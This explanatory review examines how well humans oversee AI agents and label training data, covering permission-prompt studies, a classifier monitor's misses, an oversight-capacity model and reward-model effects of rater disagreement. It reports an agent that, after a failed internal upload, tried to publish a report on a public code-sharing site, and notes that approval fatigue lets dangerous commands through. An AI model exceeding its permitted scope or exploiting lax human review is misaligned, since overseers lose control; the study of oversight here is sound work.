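Older laboratory studies of vigilance, the ability to stay alert for long periods, find that performance declines over time. People in those experiments typically watch for brief signals, so a moment's inattention can cause a miss. A post or a mammogram, by contrast, stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the decline may not occur in clinical mammogram reading, where finding disease is motivating in itself.

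Studies disagree about whether crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, get worse during a task. In *Social Turing Tests* (2012), experts and crowd workers judged whether social media profiles were fake. Both groups sped up over time. The experts remained just as accurate, while the crowd workers tended to become less accurate, although the test lasted for one survey rather than a working day. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that crowd workers stayed consistent throughout a task, possibly because they can stop when they are tired. The same paper contrasts them with US Air Force personnel, whose thinking deteriorated steadily over long compulsory shifts. Moderators on an eight-hour shift are more like the Air Force personnel, while freelance raters who choose their own hours are more like the crowd workers.

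*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) covers about ten weeks of a labelling project. Three students, all native Setswana speakers, separately labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. Agreement between them (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Meanwhile, the average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, with a clear trend for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of labelling on autopilot.

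The run lengths are weak evidence for that. If tweets with the project's final mix of labels came in random order, the average run would be about 1.6 tweets, so a few more neutral tweets in the later batches could lengthen the runs without any loss of attention. The tweets also had no independently established correct labels, so falling agreement does not show which students, if any, became less accurate.

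The time between the students' labels for the same tweet predicted agreement better than their speed did. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. A kappa of 0.98 on a subjective task might mean that they sometimes worked side by side and talked, although the software hid their labels from one another. The longest gaps also came in the later batches, when deadlines and exams were approaching, so the study cannot separate the effect of the gaps from that of waning effort. Speed did not explain the decline, because most of the drop in the students' typical time per tweet, from about 20 seconds to under 9, came before agreement fell, and they were no faster on the tweets they disagreed about.

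The project shows that agreement can collapse during a long labelling job even when the overall figure, here 0.76, looks excellent. It involved only three students at one university, so it can't show how often this happens. It also provides no evidence about the eighth hour of a shift.

### From X-rays to text

How well the visual search results apply to text depends on whether reviewers can stop searching early. A moderator will usually read all of a 12-word comment. Checking a model's answer of several pages, or a long list of changes to a program, is more like searching a suitcase. The fault may be in one line, and a reviewer who expects no fault can stop before reaching it. The experiments therefore probably predict more about safety raters who check long answers than about moderators who check short comments.

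The reviewer's threshold for flagging an item should matter for text of any length, since signal detection theory applies regardless of what is being reviewed. The direction of the shift is less certain. What counts as harassment depends partly on what else the reviewer has seen recently, whereas what counts as a gun does not. For vague categories and reviewers who seldom learn whether they were right, the experiment on unethical proposals is a better guide than the luggage studies. For clear-cut faults, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder, an increase in misses is more likely. In either case, the laboratory results are not a reliable guide to the size of the effect.

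Rarity is mostly not a problem in preference labelling, because every item calls for a choice. Raters have no rare target to miss unless they must also report unsafe answers. Long hours could still affect their choices, but the evidence on this is the most limited.

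## How well do people check the actions of AI agents?

Permission prompts are easier to study than a moderator's shift, because a researcher can insert one dangerous command among ordinary ones and record whether the user refuses it. Anthropic did this with more than a thousand people in 2026 to find out how well the prompts in Claude Code protect users and whether software would do better. It expected to find "approval fatigue", which it had described in March as people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

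### One dangerous command

For the study that Anthropic published in August, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands. Auto mode is its automated check, in which a second AI model (the classifier) decides whether an action may go ahead.

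The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers missed, while the testers blocked 6 that the classifier missed. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
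| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers did little to correct the classifier's mistakes. They blocked 5% of the commands it allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, perhaps because the danger in the commands it allowed was harder for anyone to see.

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But testers missed most dangerous commands even before fatigue could build up. If fatigue caused the whole decline, removing it would only reduce the share they missed from about 95% to about 83%.

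The prevalence effect is one likely reason new testers approved so many prompts, since nearly every prompt they had ever seen was harmless. Many had probably also got into the habit of clicking "approve" in their own work.

Some prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 31 in which the prompt gave the user too little information. Prompts typically show a command and leave the user to work out its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. This problem matters less in Anthropic's study, where the danger was supposed to be clear to anyone who read the command.

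Unlike content moderators, the testers also had other work to do while they reviewed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. Judging a single prompt properly means remembering the agent's plan, knowing what it has done so far and imagining what could go wrong.

### How much weight the result can bear

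Nothing the testers cared about was at risk. A developer whose own customer database was at risk would presumably read more carefully, so 13.6% may be too low for high-stakes work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems customers use), but the experiment didn't test how well they would do it.

Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused harmless commands (their false alarm rate), so it is hard to tell what went wrong. Suppose they refused 3% of them, roughly the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts. Their sensitivity (d′) would then be about 0.8, meaning they were poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused only 0.1%, d′ would be about 2, close to that of the people who sorted phishing emails. Their judgement would then be fine, but they would rarely refuse anything. Clearer prompts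 might help in the first case but would help much less in the second.

The fall from 17% to 5% is what we would expect from approval fatigue, but it could partly reflect differences between testers. Anthropic did not say whether it randomised where in the session the dangerous command appeared. If the command came after a fixed amount of time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would include the fastest clickers, who might have approved it at any point. Random placement within each session would reduce this problem but not remove it, because only long sessions have a fiftieth prompt.

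Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because the article that reported it also announced the switch to auto mode as the default. Writing on his blog the next day, software developer Simon Willison found it easy to believe that constant requests for approval fail, but noted that the classifier had still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Those commands were clear-cut, which probably made the classifier look more accurate than it is. In the March tests, it missed 17% of 52 risky actions that the agent had attempted in employees' sessions, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission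 Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of ambiguity with 128 prompts in which the goal is clear but the permitted scope is not. At the time, Anthropic warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of critical systems. The August study compared auto mode with the reviews people actually gave, which were rarely careful.

Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

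This comparison avoids the artificial setting but was not randomised. People who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or have worked on safer projects. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more trivial incidents in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would have been lower there even if auto mode prevented no harm.

### When people catch more

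Human approval worked much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and approved 94% of the actions the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

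They did this in an average of 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per action, so catching bad actions does not always take long. The prompts they saw described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. They also had no other work to do and made only 18 decisions, too few to become tedious, and more than a third of the actions were bad. Any of these conditions could explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers.

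The two tasks also differed in what counted as a mistake. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. This counted as overreach because nobody had asked for the call, though many travellers would welcome it. If that action is excluded, people blocked 68% of the overreach.

### What approval rates leave out

Nobody plants dangerous commands in everyday use, so companies look at how often users approve permission prompts. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March and 97% in August. When it cited the 93% figure in May, it also said that users pay less attention to each prompt the more prompts they see.

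An approval rate doesn't measure how well people check an agent's actions. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts and someone who never reads them approves 100%. Real users approve 97%, so they refuse more often than either. Some of their refusals may have stopped something dangerous, and others may only mean that the user wanted the job done another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

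The 97% approval rate also leaves out prompts that users have switched off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The approval rate may therefore leave out people who have stopped reading prompts, because they no longer see any.

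Users who turn off approval prompts don't always stop supervising the agent. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study, new users ran about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval, and the share rose with experience. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) note in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them have probably switched from checking each step in advance to watching for signs of trouble.

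Wu and colleagues also asked 203 developers how they approve seven types of agent action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were almost as likely to approve at least one type this way (61%). Reviewing the code can't make up for careless approvals, because an agent that reads a password file may leave no trace in the finished program.

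Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Respondents may have interpreted "close review" differently, and their self-reports may not match what they did.

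### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code can also propose a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. That seems plausible, since a plan comes before the work and concerns choices the user cares about. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes agents such as Devin that already ask users to approve the plan instead of each step.

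But the 39% has the same weakness as the 97%. Users can reject a safe plan because they would rather build the program another way, and unsatisfactory plans are surely far more common than dangerous commands. Testing whether people catch more danger in plans would require planting a dangerous step in one, which Anthropic's study did not do.

Some dangers never appear in a plan. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A person who had approved the upload in advance would have had no chance to object.

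People don't necessarily read more carefully when they see fewer prompts. Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each kind they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action. Overall, the rules group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach.

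People who had just written rules may have felt protected by them. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, and each person's rules determined which prompts they saw. Still, it doesn't support the idea that cutting the number of prompts is enough by itself.

Even experts facing a handful of important decisions may choose the option an AI agent favours. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a policy with the help of an AI coding agent. At four points, there were two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the analysts did not know about the coin flip. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

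Both options were reasonable, so these choices were not errors, and accepting a good argument is not the same as approving a dangerous command. Still, chance determined most of the analysts' choices, and few seem to have noticed. When they later explained their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. The effect on that recommendation was smaller and could have been due to chance. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users engage with plans, but an agent can still steer users who engage.

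### A model of limited attention

Asking a person to check more actions could make an agent less safe if every prompt uses up some of the person's attention. Turan (2026) simulated this possibility in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In the simulation, software gives each of an agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run without review, and the rest go to a person. With a lower threshold, the person sees more of the dangerous actions but is more tired when reviewing them.

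The model describes the reviewer's reliability, r, as the chance of catching a dangerous action at the ℓ-th review:

r(ℓ) = max(floor, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before performance starts to fall. Each review after that lowers reliability by a fixed amount, the slope, until reliability reaches its minimum, the floor. With a capacity of 25, a slope of 0.02 and a floor of 0.2, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. At the 50th, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. From the 65th onward, it is 0.2.

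Turan ran the model on 125 actions, of which 83 counted as dangerous. Escalating all 125 to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through. Escalating 64% of them, or 80 actions, gave the best result, letting 42% of the dangerous actions through. The reviewer then handles only the last 16 actions at the lowest reliability, compared with the last 61 when everything is escalated. This more than makes up for the dangerous actions that the software lets run unreviewed. The pattern was the same at other capacities.

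| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and says the result follows from that assumption. The simulated reviewer never recovers, even after a lunch break or a night's sleep. Turan alone decided which actions were dangerous. These include 52 that only needed someone's approval and 31 that should never have run, so missing one in the simulation would often not be a disaster. To test how much reviewers might disagree about such labels, Turan had language models play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and judge the same actions. They agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52), but people might agree more or less than that.

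Turan acknowledges that the idea of planning around a tiring reviewer is older. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, had already built a system that accounts for fatigue when deciding which cases to pass to a person. They too tested it on simulated human performance. Alves and colleagues had earlier studied how to divide cases among experts who can each handle only a limited number.

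Two thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation were dangerous, but in ordinary use nearly all are harmless. If the software escalated everything, the reviewer would mostly be checking harmless actions. That strengthens the case for escalating fewer actions, provided the software can pick out the few dangerous ones.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous actions early in a session. A reviewer who started at that level and never tired would still let through about 83% of the dangerous actions they saw, however well the software chose what to escalate. The software in Turan's model also cannot block anything itself, whereas Anthropic's classifier stopped most of the dangerous commands by blocking them. Turan proposes fitting the curve to real people next, which would require researchers to place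 dangerous prompts at random positions and record false alarms as well as misses.

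## Why do reviewers disagree, and what does that do to AI training?

Many posts and AI answers are harder to judge than a command that wipes a customer database, so two careful reviewers can reach different verdicts on the same item. Platforms rarely find out how often this happens, because one moderator's decision normally closes a case. Reddit, whose forums are run mostly by volunteer moderators, is a partial exception. Some forums publish moderation logs, which show when one moderator reverses another.

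*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million logged actions from 24 of these forums over five years. Each action approved or removed a post or comment, and a case counted as disputed if one moderator approved the item and another removed it. About one action in seven belonged to a disputed case. Each disputed case involves at least two actions, and the log covers about 3.7 million comments, so at most 8% of the comments were disputed.

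Many of these disputes were between a bot and a person. The forums use bots that remove comments containing certain words, and Alipour and colleagues count the bots as moderators. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". In 87% of disputes, a bot acted first and a person made the final decision, usually to restore the comment. Alipour and colleagues also report that 54% of disputed actions occurred in cases with no bot, which is hard to reconcile with the 87% unless disputes between people involved far more actions each.

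The log also omits disagreements unless a second moderator acts on the same comment, and the average comment drew fewer than 1.2 actions. The forums had all volunteered to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. The one-in-seven figure is therefore not an estimate for Reddit as a whole, let alone for a company's paid moderators.

Disputes were more common where moderators had to guess what a writer meant. Trolling, or posting to provoke, accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Brigading, in which members of one forum descend on another, was also more common among disputes. Rules about format, such as a minimum length, caused few disputes. These comparisons cover only the minority of comments with a usable reason in the log.

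Language models did worse on disputes between people. Alipour and colleagues gave six models each comment and the forum's rules and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. The best, a Llama model, had a macro-F1 score of 0.61 on undisputed cases that only people had handled and 0.51 on disputes between people. A coin flip would score about 0.5. The model scored 0.59 where a person had overruled a bot, so it handled the filters' cruder mistakes fairly well.

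The test's design partly explains the 0.51. The test counted the last moderator's action as correct, and in these cases another moderator had done the opposite. The models also saw only the comment, but about 40% of the log was bulk actions on whole discussions, which one comment's wording does little to explain. None of the six models is among the strongest now, but a stronger one would still have to guess at information that isn't in the comment.

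Audits measure disagreement more directly, by having two moderators judge the same items separately. *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, 2023) did this with four of the 19 moderators of a debating forum. They disagreed on 14% of 134 comments according to the paper's results, or 16% according to its discussion. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier audit of another large forum, which found 23% disagreement and a kappa of 0.46. Both samples are small. The 2023 sample also deliberately mixed comments with different histories, including some that users had reported but moderators had kept, so its disagreement rate may not match that of an ordinary queue.

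Even trained moderators fall well short of perfect agreement. *BAN-PL* (2023) reports an average kappa of 0.59 among moderators at the Polish site Wykop.pl, which trains them. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), people labelling tweets for hate speech reached a kappa of 0.50, and much of the difficulty was in telling hateful posts from merely offensive ones.

### Error, rules, context and values

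Some disagreements come from errors that a reviewer would correct on a second look, such as overlooking a slur or taking a quotation for the writer's own opinion. Better checking can fix these. Other disagreements would remain however many times reviewers looked again.

Vague rules are one reason. Koshy also surveyed 798 users of the debating forum, who strongly supported most of its rules but often disagreed with how moderators applied them. One rule requires a direct reply to a post to challenge some part of the poster's view. Users predicted that moderators would remove 39% of the comments reported for breaking it, but the moderators had removed 80%. After reading the rules, users said a rule applied about as often as moderators actually removed comments, but they were hardly better at identifying which comments the moderators had removed. Reading the rules seems to have helped users judge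 how strict to be, but not how to decide individual cases.

Reviewers who interpret a rule in the same way can still disagree when context is missing. *BAN-PL* suggests that one reason Wykop.pl's moderators agreed only modestly is that they couldn't see the context of a post, as they normally can. An insult between friends looks like harassment without the rest of the conversation. Reviewers may not realise that they lack context, though. The users in Barnoy's study saw comments with no headline or thread, yet they cited the missing context for only 1.5% of their decisions to keep a comment.

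Reviewers can also interpret a post the same way but disagree about what to do with it. In Barnoy's study, users justified 8% of their decisions to keep a comment by appealing to free speech. Age, gender, education, ethnicity and how much people used the site together explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in whether users sided more with the AI or with the professional moderators.

Kappa, whether low or high, can't show which of these causes is at work. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) argues that training raters may raise their agreement by suppressing real differences in how they interpret hate speech. Suppressing those differences can be the purpose of training moderators, because users reasonably expect the same rule to produce the same result. But in preference labelling, a developer usually wants to find out which answer people prefer.

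### Disagreement between raters, and within one

Agreement appears to be lower in preference labelling than in moderation. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels for two datasets that had previously been released only with combined labels. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four raters. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa, which treats a large disagreement as worse than a small one, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Because of the weighting, these figures are not directly comparable with the moderators' 0.59.

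Raters favoured opposite answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after Zhang and colleagues set aside pairs with only slight preferences. Three members of the team then examined disputed pairs to work out why the raters had disagreed. A disagreement could have more than one cause.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
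| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace was the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. A rater who wants advice and a rater who wants a quick answer will choose differently, and neither is wrong. But a rater who misses a false statement has made an error, even if the answer reads well.

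The percentages come from small samples, and the team inferred the causes by reading the pairs. Team members agreed only moderately on which causes applied (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58), so the table is better evidence that taste matters than of how much each kind matters.

Zhang and colleagues assume that each rater has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position*, citing decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion. They looked for raters who had judged nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored models' replies out of 100, raters gave scores at least 15 points apart to 20% of closely matched pairs. One person saw a model answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

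In their other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. The overall rate of inconsistency was 36%, but that includes pairs in which one prompt really was worse than the other. For the three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, raters gave the two prompts scores more than 15 points apart 29% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

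Inconsistency extended beyond a few careless people, and neither demographics nor political views predicted who would be inconsistent. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters were more lenient, scoring prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results instead of averaging out. The link between inconsistency and leniency could also come from the scale itself, because someone who scores most of the dangerous prompts near 100 has little room to vary. Strict raters would then look more consistent even if they were no more careful.

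Scores out of 100 may also overstate how inconsistent raters are when they give preference labels. A rater who gives two answers 60 and 40 one day and 80 and 55 the next preferred the same answer both times. The study measured inconsistency and its effect on majority verdicts, but it did not test whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

### From labels to rewards

Many reward models turn preference labels into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula:

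P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards for answers A and B, and P is the chance that a rater prefers A. P is 50% when the rewards are equal and gets closer to 100% as the gap in A's favour grows. Developers train the reward model by finding the rewards that best fit the labels. For one pair of answers with many labels, the best-fitting gap, rA − rB, is ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is now the share of labels that favour A.

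If 70% of labels favour A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. That share could mean that every rater mildly prefers A and would choose it seven times out of ten, or that 70% of raters always choose A and 30% always choose B. The gap is the same either way, because the formula uses only the share of labels. But A is a reasonable answer for everyone in the first case and the wrong answer for 30% of people in the second.

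| What the raters do | Labels for A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| All choose A 70% of the time | 70% | 0.85 |
| 70% always choose A and 30% always choose B | 70% | 0.85 |
| Choose A 90% of the time, with no labelling errors | 90% | 2.20 |
| The same, but 20% of labels are accidentally reversed | 74% | 1.05 |

Random errors weaken a preference. If a random 20% of labels are reversed, a 90% preference becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and the gap between the two answers' reward scores falls by more than half. The preferred answer still comes out ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed. But the reward model can't distinguish a strong preference with many errors from a weaker one with none. If raters make more mistakes on long technical answers than on short jokes, training will push the model harder towards good jokes than towards good technical answers, even if people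 care equally about both.

Majority voting has the opposite effect, making the preference look stronger even though no rater's opinion has changed. Zhang and colleagues describe it as standard practice to combine the raters' labels for each pair into one majority label before training. If each of three raters has a 70% chance of choosing A, their majority will choose it 78% of the time, which raises the gap from 0.85 to 1.29. With five such raters, the majority chooses A 84% of the time and the gap is 1.64.

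The main model's own training can widen the split again. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses the standard result that ideal training multiplies the model's original odds of giving answer A instead of B by exp((rA − rB)/λ), where rA and rB are the answers' reward scores and λ is the strength of a penalty for straying from the original model. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and the raters split 70/30 in favour of A. With a λ of 1, the trained model gives A 70% of the time, matching the raters. With a λ of 0.1, the odds of A are nearly 4,800 to 1, and people who prefer B almost never see it. Real training only approximates this ideal, but a weaker penalty still leads to a more one-sided model.

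Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are mainly concerned with biases that many raters share for a time. Raters who have spent weeks on distressing conversations might start to favour answers that comfort the user immediately. Suppose these raters produce 20% of labels and are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the comforting answer. That answer's overall share of labels then rises by 20% × 15, or 3 points. An even split becomes 53/47, which gives a reward gap of 0.12. If λ is 0.1, that gap more than triples the odds of the comforting answer.

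More labels collected under the same conditions would not remove a shift like this. Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and raters' labels have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels provide about as much evidence as those of 48 independent raters.

All of these figures are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to audit labels for the rater's state, but they have no data showing that the bias exists. They predict that raters will favour validating answers more as they see more distressing material. Only a company with its raters' work histories could test this, and it would also have to rule out changes in the tasks those raters received.

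Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of disagreement on reward models by training several on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and testing them on 500 new pairs from each. The gap between the scores the models gave the two answers was about as large when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed, even when training used every individual label instead of the majority's. The formula would suggest smaller gaps for disputed pairs, but a reward model has to estimate the gap for a new pair from the text, and these models apparently had not learned which features of an answer people disagree about.

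AI judges, the models developers use to evaluate other models' answers, have a similar problem. On MultiPref, an AI judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that raters disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. Zhang and colleagues also looked at the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that relies on an AI judge. For 21 of those prompts, some models complied while others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. A model trained to refuse whenever some raters thought a request unsafe would therefore score lower for refusing.

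### Noise to remove or information to keep

Developers who regard disagreement as noise can leave the disputed examples out of their data. The original public version of HelpSteer2 excluded the pairs on which raters disagreed most. This makes sense if the raters misread the answers or chose at random. But if they had different tastes, it removes the cases that show no single answer suits everyone.

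In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that forcing people to choose one answer hides from the start that they may find several acceptable. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge three AI answers to each prompt and accept as many as they liked. In one of their examples, a person might reasonably date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts, and 79% of the prompts had two or more answers that were each accepted by at least two of the three people. Keeping only the most popular answer would discard the others.

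The 79% is about what random acceptance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have given about 80% of prompts two or more answers with majority support. The figure shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but it can't show that their reasons are cultural. The participants' written explanations are better evidence for that, and Chua and colleagues give examples in which a losing answer made sense from a particular local or practical point of view.

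A reward model can preserve disagreement by predicting a range of opinion instead of a single score. Zhang and colleagues trained models that estimate both the average reward for an answer and how much raters will differ about it. A developer could then remove disputed pairs or treat them separately, without paying several raters to label everything. On MultiPref, the new model predicted individual choices as well as an ordinary reward model (66% correct for both). It was better at telling strongly disputed pairs from agreed ones, though still far from reliable. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing.

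Other methods model the raters themselves. In jury learning, which Koshy and colleagues describe, a model predicts how each rater would label an item. Whoever runs the system then chooses which raters' predicted views should count. A forum for cancer patients could give more weight to patients, while a general news site might use a broad mix of raters.

MaxMin-RLHF, a method that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, fits separate reward models to groups with different preferences and is designed to raise the reward of the worst-served group. In a made-up example of how this can change the result, 70% of people belong to group 1 and 30% to group 2.

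| Answer | Reward for group 1 | Reward for group 2 | Weighted average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

An ordinary average favours A, which group 2 strongly dislikes, while MaxMin favours C, which both groups find acceptable. But MaxMin also gives a small group considerable power. If a third group made up 1% of people and gave C a reward of 0, MaxMin could reject C even though it suits the other 99%. The third group would barely affect an ordinary average. Choosing between the two rules is a decision about fairness that collecting more labels won't settle.

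Choosing which groups to model is also hard. Demographic categories are easy to collect but may add little. Koshy and colleagues report that knowing raters' demographics gave jury learning only limited gains in accuracy on toxic comments. Learning each rater's habits avoids the need to choose groups, but it requires many labels from the same person and describes the people a vendor happened to hire rather than the people who will use the model.

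Ghafouri and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a group model can only preserve preferences that exist. If a rater scores the same greeting 10 one day and 100 another, a personalised reward model will fit that random variation as if it were a preference. The objection is strongest for trivial exchanges and unfamiliar moral questions, and weakest where one answer is plainly better. It also applies to majority voting, which counts the same unstable labels.

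Some disagreements need a single decision even if every preference is real. A model has to either help with a dangerous request or refuse it, and a majority can be wrong about a fact. Chua and colleagues accept that an unpopular answer may be invalid, but their method cannot directly separate such answers from valid minority views.

Repeating a few items would help a developer decide how to treat a disagreement between raters. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters a small set of the same items again, sometimes in different words. If two raters disagree but each makes the same choice weeks later, the difference is probably real, but if their choices change, it may just be noise. Repeating items won't reveal when raters consistently understand the question differently, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. A developer would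 have to ask them what they meant and then write clearer instructions.

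## What does the work do to reviewers' mental health?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worried that weeks of distressing conversations could skew a rater's labels. Those conversations could also make the rater ill. Most of what researchers know about this risk comes from studying moderators, many of whom spend hours a day reviewing violence, terrorism and child abuse.

The most commonly discussed illness is post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which a traumatic event leaves someone with unwanted memories, constant alertness and a need to avoid reminders. The American Psychiatric Association's 2013 diagnostic manual lists repeated exposure to the details of other people's trauma as a possible cause, but includes exposure through a screen only when it is part of someone's job. Moderators who repeatedly watch videos of killings at work can therefore qualify for the diagnosis. Researchers also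 measure depression and secondary traumatic stress, which is trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering.

### Questionnaires and clinical interviews

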